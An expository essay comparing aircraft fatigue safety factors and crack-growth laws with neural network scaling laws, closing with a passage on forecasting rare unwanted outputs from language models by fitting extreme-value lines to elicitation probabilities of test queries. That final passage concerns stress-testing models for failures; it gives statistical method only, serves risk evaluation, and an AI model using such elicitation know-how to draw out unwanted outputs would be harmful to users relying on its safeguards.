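In the mid-1950s, British military engineers recommended dividing the life of a tested airframe by 3⅓. They based this factor on fatigue tests that broke large numbers of wings, tailplanes and other aluminium components. Most failures began at joints where the fasteners carried a high load and the parts rubbed against each other. Cardrick and Pike report that people believed the factor of 3⅓ corresponded to three standard deviations, with an allowance for having only one specimen. If so, the formula above implies a σ of 0.12. Where nobody monitored the loads on an aircraft in service, the rules added a further factor of 1.5, for a total of 5.

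In later tests on aluminium lugs, which represented the joints that had broken in the 1950s, the factor of 3⅓ corresponded to a failure probability of about one in 1,000. But this held only for loads severe enough to give a safe life of roughly 6,000 to 9,000 flying hours. Scatter grows as loads get lighter, so the same factor gives a different risk when the loads change.

This led to changes for two British aircraft. The Royal Air Force's weapons training loaded the Hawk trainer more severely than the manufacturer's fatigue test had. Cardrick and Pike recommended a factor of 3 for that role, and estimated that the longer life would save about £50 million. The Tornado's test loads were more severe than its service loads. Its factor rose to 4, but the gentler service loads lengthened its typical life by more than enough to compensate.

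The safety factor of 3⅓ did not suit every part of an aircraft. For older transport aircraft, Cardrick and Pike calculated that joints whose fasteners carry less load, and smoothly curved corners, should have only about half the life that this factor would allow. In extreme cases, keeping it could raise the chance of a critical crack from one in 1,000 to nearly one in 20. The lognormal formula gives a similar risk of about one in 40 if a part that needs a factor of 6⅔ for a one-in-1,000 risk is given 3⅓ instead. So a factor used for 40 years could be more than enough for some parts but too small for others, and finding out which required measuring the scatter in fatigue life for each kind of part.

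### Testing whole aircraft and recording their loads

The FAA considers full-scale tests the most reliable way to find out how a structure resists fatigue. A rig applies the loads of flight, landing and cabin pressure to a whole airframe or a major section of one. The load sequence typically represents a tenth of the service life, and the laboratory repeats it for as long as the test requires. To save time, engineers leave out loads too small to do damage. Afterwards they may take the structure apart to look for cracks, including in places where calculations had predicted none.

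Such a test can take years, so the FAA may approve a new airliner before it ends. Until then, no aircraft of that type may fly more than half the number of cycles the test structure has completed. If the test structure has completed 20,000 cycles, for instance, each aircraft is limited to 10,000. A problem should therefore appear in the test first, if the test represents service conditions.

Two aircraft with the same number of flying hours may have used up very different amounts of their fatigue life. *The Lead Crack Fatigue Lifing Framework* (Molent, Barter and Wanhill, 2010) describes how the Royal Australian Air Force accounts for this in its F/A-18 fighters. The design life is 6,000 hours and the scatter factor is 2.8, so the test structure had to survive the equivalent of 16,800 hours. Engineers track each aircraft's estimated fatigue damage in service with an index, which reaches its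 limit of 1 when the damage equals that of 6,000 standard hours, so an aircraft flown harder than the standard reaches the limit in fewer flying hours.

Differences in loads can cause more variation in fatigue life than differences between structures. Wang, Liao and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.10 in log life from 149 groups of tests on small specimens, reported in *Study on the Fatigue Scatter Factor Under Severe Load Spectrum*. The records of more than 200 aircraft in service gave a standard deviation of 0.18 in the damage done by their loads. Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.206. Three standard deviations correspond to a factor of 4.1, close to the 4 that Chinese military rules normally require for average loads.

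If engineers knew exactly what loads each aircraft had met, only the 0.10 would remain and the factor could drop to 2.0 at the same risk. That figure is optimistic, because small specimens don't show all the variation in complete aircraft, and the FAA warns against using their scatter to set full-scale factors. Still, it shows how far load recorders on aircraft could reduce the margin. Cardrick and Pike think load monitoring is perhaps the main reason Britain avoided the problems that turned the US Air Force against safe lives in the mid-1960s.

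### Setting an inspection interval

Damage tolerance instead assumes that the part already has a crack. Engineers calculate how long the crack would take to grow from the smallest size an inspector can reliably find to the size at which the structure no longer has the required strength. They then schedule inspections within that time.

The crack-growth curve can come from the Paris law or from direct measurement. Molent and colleagues measured growth on the fracture surfaces of aircraft parts and test specimens, from depths of a few micrometres to many millimetres. Under the mixed loads of service, the crack that led to failure usually grew approximately exponentially:

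a = a₀ · e^(λt)

Here a₀ is the starting depth, t is the time in flying hours and λ is a constant for the material, location and loads. The typical starting flaw is equivalent to a crack 0.01 mm deep, and the critical depth in highly stressed parts is typically about 10 mm.

Suppose such a crack takes 20,000 hours to grow from 0.01 mm to 10 mm. Then λ is ln(1,000)/20,000, or 0.000345 per hour, and the crack doubles in depth about every 2,000 hours. If inspectors can find a crack 1.27 mm deep, they have ln(10/1.27)/λ, or about 5,970 hours, before it reaches 10 mm. Inspecting every 2,990 hours gives them two chances to find it.

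For aircraft with special permission to fly for a short time with a known crack, the FAA tells engineers to divide the growth time by a conservative number and allow at least two opportunities to detect further growth. If two inspections each had an independent 90% chance of finding the crack, both would miss it 1% of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because both inspections could miss a crack hidden under the head of a bolt.

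The inspection interval depends heavily on what inspectors can see. If the smallest crack they can find is 6.35 mm deep, only 1,310 hours remain once a crack reaches that depth, so they have to inspect about every 660 hours. By then the crack has been too small to find for 93% of its life. British rules therefore kept safe lives for compact, highly stressed parts that are hard to reach, where cracks that are only just visible can already weaken the part appreciably.

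This calculation allows for an error of about a factor of two in the growth rate, or more if the engineers choose a larger divisor. If the crack grows twice as fast as predicted, it takes about 2,990 hours to go from 1.27 mm to 10 mm, and inspectors on the original schedule still get one chance to find it. If it grows three times as fast, it takes only 1,990 hours and could pass from undetectable to critical between two inspections. An error in predicting when the crack starts matters much less, because the calculation assumes that it has already started.

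The method also does not depend on one particular growth law. In exponential growth, a crack's speed is proportional to its length. Frost and Dugdale proposed this law, and Paris had judged it inadequate in 1962, but the Paris law gives the same result when m is 2 and geometry has no effect. For one aluminium alloy under fighter loads, Molent and colleagues found that growth rate rose as crack depth to a power between 1.01 and 1.27, whereas a Paris exponent of 3 or 4 would give 1.5 or 2. They note that researchers have proposed at least 186 crack-growth laws, and that in the right circumstances one may work as well as another. Australia bases retirement decisions for several types of aircraft partly on a rule that differs from the textbook one and comes from cracks in the parts concerned.

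### Learning from aircraft in service

According to the FAA, engineers may revise a permitted life once the aircraft is flying, after comparing the original calculation with service experience, recording actual loads, or running fatigue tests on parts that operators have removed. Used parts are especially informative if their loads were recorded. But the FAA does not accept inspections alone as grounds for extending the safe life of a small aeroplane. The part with the shortest life usually sets the limit, and other parts may have lives only slightly longer.

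Molent and colleagues give an example from a bulkhead in the F/A-18. They measured cracks in dismantled parts from aircraft in service and combined them with cracks from two full-scale tests. For each crack, they drew an exponential curve from the starting flaw through the measured depth and extended it to 4.32 mm, the thickness of the metal at its thinnest point. They then averaged the logarithms of the resulting lives and divided the average life by 2.8.

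The new limit on the damage index was 1.0, the same as the old one. They call this match purely fortuitous. Every individual estimate was above 1.0. The revision still relied on extrapolation, since the cracks in service had not yet reached 4.32 mm, but it started from real cracks in the right place under real loads. It could just as easily have shortened the permitted life.

### The Comet

In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. De Havilland had already fatigue-tested a section of the cabin, which withstood about 18,000 pressure cycles. Dividing that result by today's safety factor of 4.96 would still have allowed each aircraft about 3,600 flights, so it would not have prevented either accident.

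According to the record of the British court of inquiry, the company's test was flawed because it used a cabin section from earlier strength tests, in which the pressure had risen to as much as twice its normal value. Those loads stretched the metal around the corners of the windows and left it in compression, which delayed fatigue cracks. The cabins that carried passengers had never been exposed to such high pressure. Government investigators put another Comet, which had already flown, into a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until its cabin burst, after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights. Dividing that by a safety factor of 4.96 would have given a limit of about 620 flights, fewer than either of the aircraft that broke up had flown.

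So the scatter between individual Comets was within a normal margin, but the test had measured the life of a different kind of cabin. To avoid this mismatch, the FAA now tells manufacturers of small aeroplanes to trim the rare highest loads from a fatigue test so that those loads do not stretch the metal locally. It also tells anyone testing for a longer life to use an airframe that has never flown, since an unrecorded overload may have changed a used airframe's resistance to fatigue. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) says that if the loads or structure in an airliner test differ too much from the real ones, "no amount of fatigue testing will suffice".

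Before 1957, the only US fatigue rule for small aeroplanes was that designers should avoid details that concentrate stress. An amendment that year required a fatigue assessment of pressurised cabins. Manufacturers could either set a safe life or make the cabin fail-safe, meaning that the rest of the structure can carry the load after one element breaks.

### The F-111

In 1969 the US Air Force lost an F-111 after only about 100 flying hours. A compact, highly stressed part had a serious manufacturing defect in a place that was hard to inspect. If sound parts lasted 20,000 hours, it would have taken a scatter factor of 200 to retire this one in time. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.14, a life of 100 hours would be more than 16 standard deviations below the typical life. Scatter factors account for variation among sound parts, not for defects like this one, so testing more sound parts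 would not have revealed the danger.

The US Air Force responded by requiring designers to assume that a flaw is present from the first flight, which protects against rare defects but shortens the calculated life of a part. For a part that relies on slow crack growth, the 1974 specification set the assumed crack at 1.27 mm deep at the corner of a hole, or 3.18 mm deep in a surface away from holes. In the exponential example above, a part with the 1.27 mm crack lasts 5,970 hours, whereas one with an ordinary 0.01 mm flaw lasts 20,000.

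Molent and colleagues call these sizes questionable or arbitrary and report a consensus that they can make predicted lives too short. But they also cite John Lincoln, who held in 1985 that more than ten years of data had validated the requirements. The two sides are partly discussing different flaws, since Australian engineers start from the flaws that most parts contain, while the American sizes are meant to cover exceptional parts as well.

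Britain kept the safe life instead, because its engineers doubted that anyone could rely on a crack-growth calculation for a part whose cracks are detectable for only a short time. They made good practice a condition of using it. Materials had to be tough and consistent, factories had to be able to make the part reliably with standard processes, and operators had to protect it from corrosion and accidental damage. This reduces the chance of a gross defect but offers little protection if one occurs, whereas the American rule accepts that defects will occur and limits their effects. Cardrick and Pike defend the British approach by saying that a combat aircraft is about as unlikely to be lost to fatigue as a driver is to die in a road accident.

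### Many small cracks at once

Fail-safe structures and inspections both depend on the metal around a crack being sound. That metal may not be sound in an old aircraft, where many identical parts may have carried the same stress for the same number of flights. Small cracks can then form at every hole in a row of rivets at about the same time. Each crack may be too small for inspectors to find, but together they can weaken the joint until it no longer stops a larger crack. Engineers call this widespread fatigue damage.

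R. D. J. Maxwell warned in 1973 that many interacting cracks would limit the life of fail-safe structures in a way that tests did not normally cover. In 1988, a large section of cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. According to Rissardo and Chaves, this accident was the main reason for new rules on widespread damage.

The 1998 guidance called for manufacturers of new airliners to test a full-scale structure for at least twice the intended service life and then search it for such damage. Later rules added a limit of validity, a number of flights or hours beyond which no aircraft of that type may operate. According to the 2011 guidance, any aircraft that flies long enough without modification will develop widespread damage, and manufacturers may not rely on inspections alone to prevent it.

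If a test structure keeps its required strength for 120,000 flights, operators must replace or modify the vulnerable areas after 40,000 flights, a third of the tested life. If inspectors can find the small cracks, operators may instead begin special inspections at 40,000 flights and delay the replacement or modification until 60,000. Rissardo and Chaves compare this approach to a safe life. Inspection had begun to take the place of the safe life thirty years earlier, but the safe life was needed again for cases in which inspection fails.

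A result from a small specimen needs such a large reduction here because a row of holes, like a chain, fails at its weakest link. If lives follow a Weibull distribution with shape parameter α, the first failure among n identical details comes at n^(−1/α) times the life of one. For aluminium, with α = 4, the first of 100 holes cracks at 0.32 times the life of a single hole.

One published method multiplies the fatigue life by four reduction factors. For a small aluminium specimen that represents less than 1% of the structure, the factors are 0.32 for 99% reliability, 0.7 for the limited number of tests, 0.28 for the size of the structure and 0.7 for the simplicity of the test. Their product is 0.044, which divides the life by 23. Rissardo and Chaves consider some of this reduction excessive, because the chain calculation treats the first crack as the failure of the whole structure.

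### Measured variation or the unknown?

These cases bear on a dispute about what safety factors are for. One view is that a safety factor is a rough substitute for a probability calculation, which engineers should use instead when they have enough data. The other is that it also protects against things nobody has measured or thought of. Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two methods complement each other. Probabilistic assessment helps engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors can deal with dangers whose probability can't be meaningfully estimated. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, makes the same point about safe design in general.

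The practical case for probabilities is strong. The same safety factor can leave very different risks, as the British range from one in 1,000 to one in 20 shows. Wang and colleagues object that uniform factors make many parts heavier than they need to be and may leave a few dangerous. A margin can also make it hard to tell how safe a structure is. According to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, engineers generally don't know how much spare strength buildings have, because few structures collapse and people rarely measure the stresses in them. With probabilities, an engineer can at least see which assumption contributes most to the risk.

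Defenders of safety factors can reply that engineers often have to decide before they have such data. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, treat the factors as a way to decide from incomplete data, not as a standard of what makes a decision right. On that account, a factor like the FAA's 8 can be reasonable even if nobody can derive it. But it should have a good record in similar cases, and there is no such record for a new kind of structure.

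In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder notes that a Bayesian analysis, which can use judgement as well as data to assign probabilities, should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that engineers in practice still add other protections. One is robustness, the ability of a structure to survive local damage.

An invented example shows how much gross defects can matter. Suppose that with a scatter factor of 4.96, a sound component has a one in 4,500 chance of cracking early, which is the FAA's figure. Suppose also that one component in 1,000 has a gross defect that will make it crack early whatever the factor. The total risk of early cracking is then about one in 820. Raising the factor to 8 nearly eliminates early cracks in sound components but reduces the total risk by only 18%. Keeping the factor at 4.96 and adding an inspection that finds nine out of ten defective components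 reduces it by 74%.

The figure of one in 1,000 is hard to estimate, because fatigue tests on sound components cannot provide it and a factory that has just changed its process may have no relevant records. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about structural design codes, argue that too much attention to safety factors disguises the real risk, because the greatest danger to the public comes from gross errors in design or construction. Even if the true figure were one in 5,000, the inspection in the example would still be worth having, because it would reduce the total risk by more than 40%. The larger safety factor would reduce it by about 52%, and the two together would leave only about one component in 45,000 at risk.

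## How well founded are the scaling laws for a neural network's loss?

Developers use the scaling law for loss mainly to plan training runs that they can afford only once. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of text, so with a fixed computing budget C, a larger model must be trained on less text. The model size that gives the lowest loss at each budget also follows a power law, N ∝ C^a. The first two influential estimates of a led to conflicting advice about whether to spend most of any extra computing power on a bigger model or to increase model size and text in equal proportion.

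### Two recipes from similar experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as computing power raised to the exponent 0.88. They lowered the exponent to 0.73 after correcting for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between parameter updates. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.5. With ten times the computing power, an exponent of 0.73 means using a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text, while 0.5 means using 3.2 times as much of both.

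The first recipe influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, which had only 67 billion parameters but outperformed larger models trained with a similar amount of computing power, because it learned from much more text. For the computing power used to train Chinchilla, the uncorrected formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives an optimum of about 3.8 trillion parameters and 26 billion tokens. The same computing power can train a model of Chinchilla's size on about 1.5 trillion tokens.

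Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found the causes by starting from a close copy of the earlier setup and changing one thing at a time. They made more than 900 training runs with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. At each budget they estimated the best model size, and then they fitted a line through those sizes on log-log axes. These are the results for one of their two text collections, where R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

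| Change to the setup | Exponent a | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None (copy of the 2020 setup) | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The last layer turns the network's internal result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the computing power by about 10% for the larger models and by about 90% for the smallest. During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) rises gradually. The 2020 setup fixed warm-up at about 1.6 billion tokens, so small models had to train on more text than was otherwise best for them to complete it. The fixed batch size also hurt small models, because it left them only a few hundred adjustments per run.

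Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the way the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Porian and colleagues found that this mattered little, since the exponent reached 0.5 even when the learning rate did not fall.

The important mistakes all affected small models most, so they changed the slope of the line. A mistake of equal proportion at every size would have shifted the line without tilting it. The line was still almost perfectly straight at every step, so the mistakes did not show in the fit.

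A poor split of the budget is also hard to notice in small experiments, because the loss changes little near the best split. If both exponents in the loss formula are 0.35, close to the re-analysed values for Chinchilla, the terms for size and data are equal at the best split. Doubling the model and halving the text then raises their sum by only 3%. At Chinchilla's budget, the uncorrected formula gives a model 56 times too large, which more than doubles the sum.

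### How much data the fits rest on

Researchers settled this disagreement by retraining small models. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same if the original experiments are fully described, but many papers don't describe them fully. Of the 51 papers in the *(Mis)Fitting* survey, 45 give a fitted scaling law, but only 28 describe how the researchers fitted the curve. Analysis code comes with 19, and 17 provide the measured scores or the saved models. Fifteen don't explain how parameters or training operations were counted, although the choice of count alone changed the exponent by 0.13 in the table above.

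Even Hoffmann and colleagues' formula failed a replication, in which *Chinchilla Scaling* could not recover the published constants. In the formula, the best model size grows with training compute C as C^(β/(α+β)), where α and β are the exponents for model size and data. The original constants imply an exponent of 0.46 and the new ones imply 0.51. Because the new exponent is closer to 0.5, the correction supports the advice to increase model size and training text in equal proportion, even though it undermines the fit published with that advice.

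Most of the papers that state their number of data points used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters, and researchers have not agreed on how far beyond the data a fit remains accurate. Fatigue laboratories have also often worked with few specimens, about four per group in Young and Ekvall's collection, but they can usually test the alloy that will be used, at stresses close to those in service. A scaling law is meant to predict the loss of a large model that is too expensive to train repeatedly.

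A neural scaling law also needs more runs at each size than an S-N curve needs specimens at each stress. Basquin's line passes through the middle of the results, so a few specimens locate it roughly. The neural law describes the lowest loss that any training settings can reach at a given size, so every badly tuned run lies above it. Lourie and colleagues couldn't see their law with 4 combinations of settings per size, or estimate it reliably with 16. With 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. They fitted it to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it at 67 and 134 million, and tested it at 268 million.

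Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rare for them. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But small runs take little compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, training compute grows as the square of the size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

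This is encouraging evidence that the law holds at small sizes, since many researchers had concluded that it did not. But the test model was only about eight times as large as the largest model in the fit, while Chinchilla was about 2,000 times as large.

### Why small errors grow

Even if the power law is exactly right, errors in the measurements grow with distance. Suppose a laboratory measures the loss at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, knows the floor exactly, and makes an independent random error of 1% in each loss above the floor. For a straight line fitted to the logarithms, the standard error of a prediction is

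1% × √(1/4 + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where x is the logarithm of the size to be predicted, the xᵢ are those of the four measured sizes, and x̄ is their average. The error is 0.5% in the middle of the data, 2.0% at 268 million parameters and 5.4% at 67 billion.

A forecast far beyond the data depends mostly on the loss floor, the value the curve approaches as models grow, and results from small models barely constrain it. Lourie and colleagues estimated the same law several times independently, using 128 runs each time. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, and the estimated floors varied widely.

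Whether two fits share a floor can reverse a practical decision. A language model contains normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through it, and designers can place them before or after each main processing step. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each design using models with 4 and 34 million parameters, then checked both at 134 million. Placing the layers before each step worked better over the range they tested. The other design seemed to win eventually at larger sizes when each design had its own floor, but not when both shared one. They chose to place the layers before each step, partly because they trusted the fits most near the data and partly because the other design was harder to tune.

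### Why would loss follow a power law?

Some explanations start from power laws in the text itself. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k. In a simple model of learning, text consists of separate facts, and the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to k^(−s), with s > 1. The learner knows a fact after seeing it once.

After D tokens, the learner has probably seen every fact with a frequency above about 1/D, which means roughly the first D^(1/s) facts. If it knows the first K facts, the rest make up a share of the text proportional to K^(1−s). Substituting K = D^(1/s) gives an error proportional to D^(−(s−1)/s). If memory instead limits the learner to N facts, the error is proportional to N^(−(s−1)). Because the frequency of facts falls as a power of their rank, each doubling of data or memory removes a fixed fraction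 of the remaining error.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) reviews this model and proves similar results under broader assumptions. Measurements of how the information in a text grows with its length suggest an s of about 1.25, which gives exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 and 0.076, respectively. Their formula had no floor, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* shows that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size, which could explain much of the shortfall. But the re-analysed Chinchilla exponents, 0.366 and 0.348, are well above the predictions. Dębowski concludes that theory probably cannot account for all the variation among measured exponents, and adds that nobody seems to have derived the law for computing power yet.

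The loss can follow a power law even when the training text doesn't contain one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained small neural networks, similar to language models, to predict each next point in random paths through a graph of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Neither the paths nor the links followed a power law, but the loss did, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data.

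Part of the explanation is sampling error. A learner could count how often each point follows another. The squared error of such a count and the loss above the floor both shrink in proportion to 1/D, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. So different processes can produce a power law in the loss, and the power law alone isn't enough to tell which one did.

### Predicting an exponent from text

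*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the most specific theory of the exponent for language. It covers the case in which data, rather than model size or computing power, limits the loss. In this theory, more text lets a model use words further back.

The first step is to find how far back a model can look. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the number of tokens n between them, roughly as n^(−β), where β is now a property of the text and not the exponent in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlation is proportional to D^(−1/2). A model can detect the correlation only where it exceeds the noise, so setting the two equal gives the greatest useful distance:

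n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The second step is to find how much those extra words help. The lowest loss possible for a predictor that sees the previous n tokens falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). Putting n* in place of n gives

loss above the limit ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

This assumes that the model quickly learns to use the words within its reach, so its performance is limited by how far back it can reach. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for short distances and found that the errors in using nearby words fell faster than the overall loss.

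They tested the theory on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141. They trained GPT-2-style models on both collections and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. The slopes of the measured loss curves agreed with the predictions within the uncertainties over most of the range. The loss curves for different context lengths also fell close to a single curve when rescaled using γ and β, which would be less likely if the theory were wrong.

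No constant in the prediction comes from fitting the loss curve it predicts. But Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because there are far too many possible contexts to calculate it purely by counting words in the text. Other kinds of model gave similar values, including one that looks up matching passages, which suggests that γ is a property of the text rather than of the model.

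The uncertainty of ±0.025 in the WikiText exponent also matters when extrapolating far. With a thousand times as much data, the predicted loss above the limit would fall to between 32% and 45% of its starting value. The useful context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models can take in more than 100,000 tokens at once and learn from trillions.

The theory indicates that the loss curve should bend away from the predicted power law once n* reaches the longest context a model can take in, because more data can then no longer increase n*. In WikiText, the correlations also decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change there too. Knowing the mechanism helps in the same way with the Paris law, whose users expect one bend near the threshold and another near the toughness. The theory of loss has predicted exponents better than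 the blunting model of crack growth, which gives an exponent of 2 for metals that mostly have higher ones. But the blunting model also gives a rough growth rate, while Cagnetta and colleagues predict only the slope of the loss curve, not its height.

### Early physics or a flexible curve?

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that gaps like these are normal in a young science. Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm all found laws by measurement, and others explained them later. The paper argues that neural networks should be easier to explain than most natural systems, because researchers know the exact rule by which training changes them and can record every parameter at every step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues think the regularity of the loss strongly suggests a simple explanation, but they write that "we still do not know" why the loss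 follows a power law or what sets the exponent.

This is a reasonable argument for continuing to look, but a weaker reason to trust the present formula, because a list of famous laws leaves out regularities that did not last, such as the fourth power in Paris's early crack-growth data. Boyle's law also has the same exponent for every gas at moderate pressure, but Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that neural exponents can change with how a network learns or how researchers prepare the data.

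Estimates of the data exponent for language vary widely. The Kaplan and Chinchilla experiments gave values of 0.095, 0.285 and 0.366, Cagnetta and colleagues predicted 0.141 to 0.185, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports about 0.5. Doubling the data removes 6% of the loss if the exponent is 0.095, and 29% of the loss above the floor if it is 0.5. The studies used different texts, and only some subtracted a floor, so they did not all measure the same quantity. In this respect the exponents resemble those in the Paris law, which engineers have to measure for each metal and set of conditions.

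In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Lavie and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that the form of the law may itself be an artefact of fits with too few adjustable constants. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds a term for size to a term for data, so the size exponent must be the same for any amount of data. Lavie and colleagues instead fitted a separate curve for each amount of data, each with its own floor and exponent. They also trained a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D, and its errors were smaller than the formula's, including on losses it had not been fitted to. They recommend giving up the two-term formula, which they say lacks a strong theoretical basis. But there is little reason to trust a general-purpose predictor of this kind far outside the range of the data.

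Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a more elaborate formula in which several straight stretches on log-log axes join smoothly. It predicted points held back from the fit considerably more accurately than the standard formula did over a varied set of tasks. Some of this advantage comes from cases the standard formula can't represent, such as a loss that rises again when the learning rate is too high. Still, if Caballero and colleagues are right, an ordinary scaling law may be one straight stretch of a longer curve, as the Paris law turned out to be.

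The objection weakens the case for the exact formula more than the case for the broad pattern. Loss has fallen steadily with scale in many experiments, and power laws fit it much better than exponentials do. Several formulas may give nearly the same loss for a moderate extrapolation, but they differ in their exponents, their floors and the loss they predict for a much larger model.

### Does a lower loss mean better performance?

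An engineer who knows a crack's length can use the metal's toughness to calculate the load that will break the part. There is no comparable formula for converting a model's loss into its score on an exam or a reasoning test. Some researchers have fitted formulas relating the two, usually by assuming that the score is a linear function of a simple transformation of the loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed such a line closely. On the others, as the loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then dropped, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend.

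The choice of text for measuring loss also affected the results. On a conversational question-answering test, one training collection looked better when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, and another looked better when they measured it on computer code. Details of the test had an effect too. Scores on a common-sense quiz rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which offered more answer choices. In at least one case, the range of models was too narrow to show a trend. Scores on a reading test showed none among models with similar losses but a clearer one in a more varied group. Lourie, Hu and Cho leave open the possibility that better methods will make more tasks predictable.

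The best reply is that much of this disorder comes from comparing models trained on different text. Lourie and colleagues, in their 2026 work on small models, cite evidence that models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, settings, architecture or how they divide text into tokens. In their own comparison of the two normalization designs, scores from both followed a common trend on several easy tests, consistent with that evidence.

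If this holds generally, a developer who keeps the training text fixed can choose between two designs by their loss alone. But the developer may still be unable to predict the scores. Two models with a loss of 2.5 might both fail a test that two models with a loss of 2.4 both pass, and a developer who had only measured losses above 2.5 couldn't foresee the jump from those measurements. The rule also doesn't help a developer improve the training text, because changing the text breaks the link between loss and ability.

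Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested how well a model's average loss predicts its scores on individual tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to score for each of 66 tasks, using models trained on 24 collections of text. Even when they supplied the true future loss, the curves' predictions were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points. A neural network given the scores from the first fifth of a training run, along with the probabilities the model assigned to individual tokens, was off by an average of 1.99 points.

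The early scores account for much of the improvement. A version that was given those scores but no information about loss still did better than the S-shaped curves on nine of ten groups of tests in one benchmark collection. These results do not contradict the rule for fixed text, because the models were trained on different texts. They do show that it is risky to apply a fitted relation between loss and score to a new kind of model. The S-shaped curves' errors were about four times as large on model families absent from the fit as on repeat runs of models included in it.

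## How well do power-law fits predict the failures of neural networks?

A developer can measure a finished model's exam performance directly, but a rare failure may never occur during testing. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast rare failures from elicitation probabilities. A test query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the unwanted output.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

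The first step is to estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted output. If that output is one exact sentence, researchers can calculate its probability directly by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. If the output could take many forms, they have to send the same query many times and count the bad answers. A hundred answers per query are too few to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from zero.

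Jones and colleagues then convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line of scores can't produce an impossible forecast. Next they rank the queries. In a test of m queries, they treat the highest score as the level that a fraction 1/(m+1) of all queries exceed, the second highest as the level for 2/(m+1), and so on. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

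log S(ψ) = a·ψ + b

The slope a is negative because high scores are rare. To forecast the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting back to probabilities gives the power law from the first section, −log Q(n) = K·n^(−c), with c = −1/a. In that section's invented example, the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 queries have scores of −2.22 and −1.93, so each tenfold increase in n adds about 0.29 to the score.

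The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in big samples. Engineers use the same theory when they treat a row of rivet holes as a chain that fails at its weakest link. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. In the Gumbel type, the fraction S of cases above a high score falls exponentially with the score, so log S plotted against the score is a straight line.

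The theorem doesn't determine which type applies to a given model. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with the neural scaling law as intuition for Gumbel. They reason that sending more queries and keeping the worst one is a kind of optimisation, and that a model's loss falls as a power of the effort spent on optimising it. The theorem gives a general mathematical reason to expect some regularity in the tail, but neither it nor the analogy provides a mechanism for this particular line.

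The ten points also cover only a tenfold range, from about ten queries in m to one in m, however large the test. Paris had complained that single crack-growth tests covered less than a tenfold range, too little to determine a slope. The line fitted to the ten points is extrapolated to as much as 900 times the size of the test.

### How far off the forecasts were

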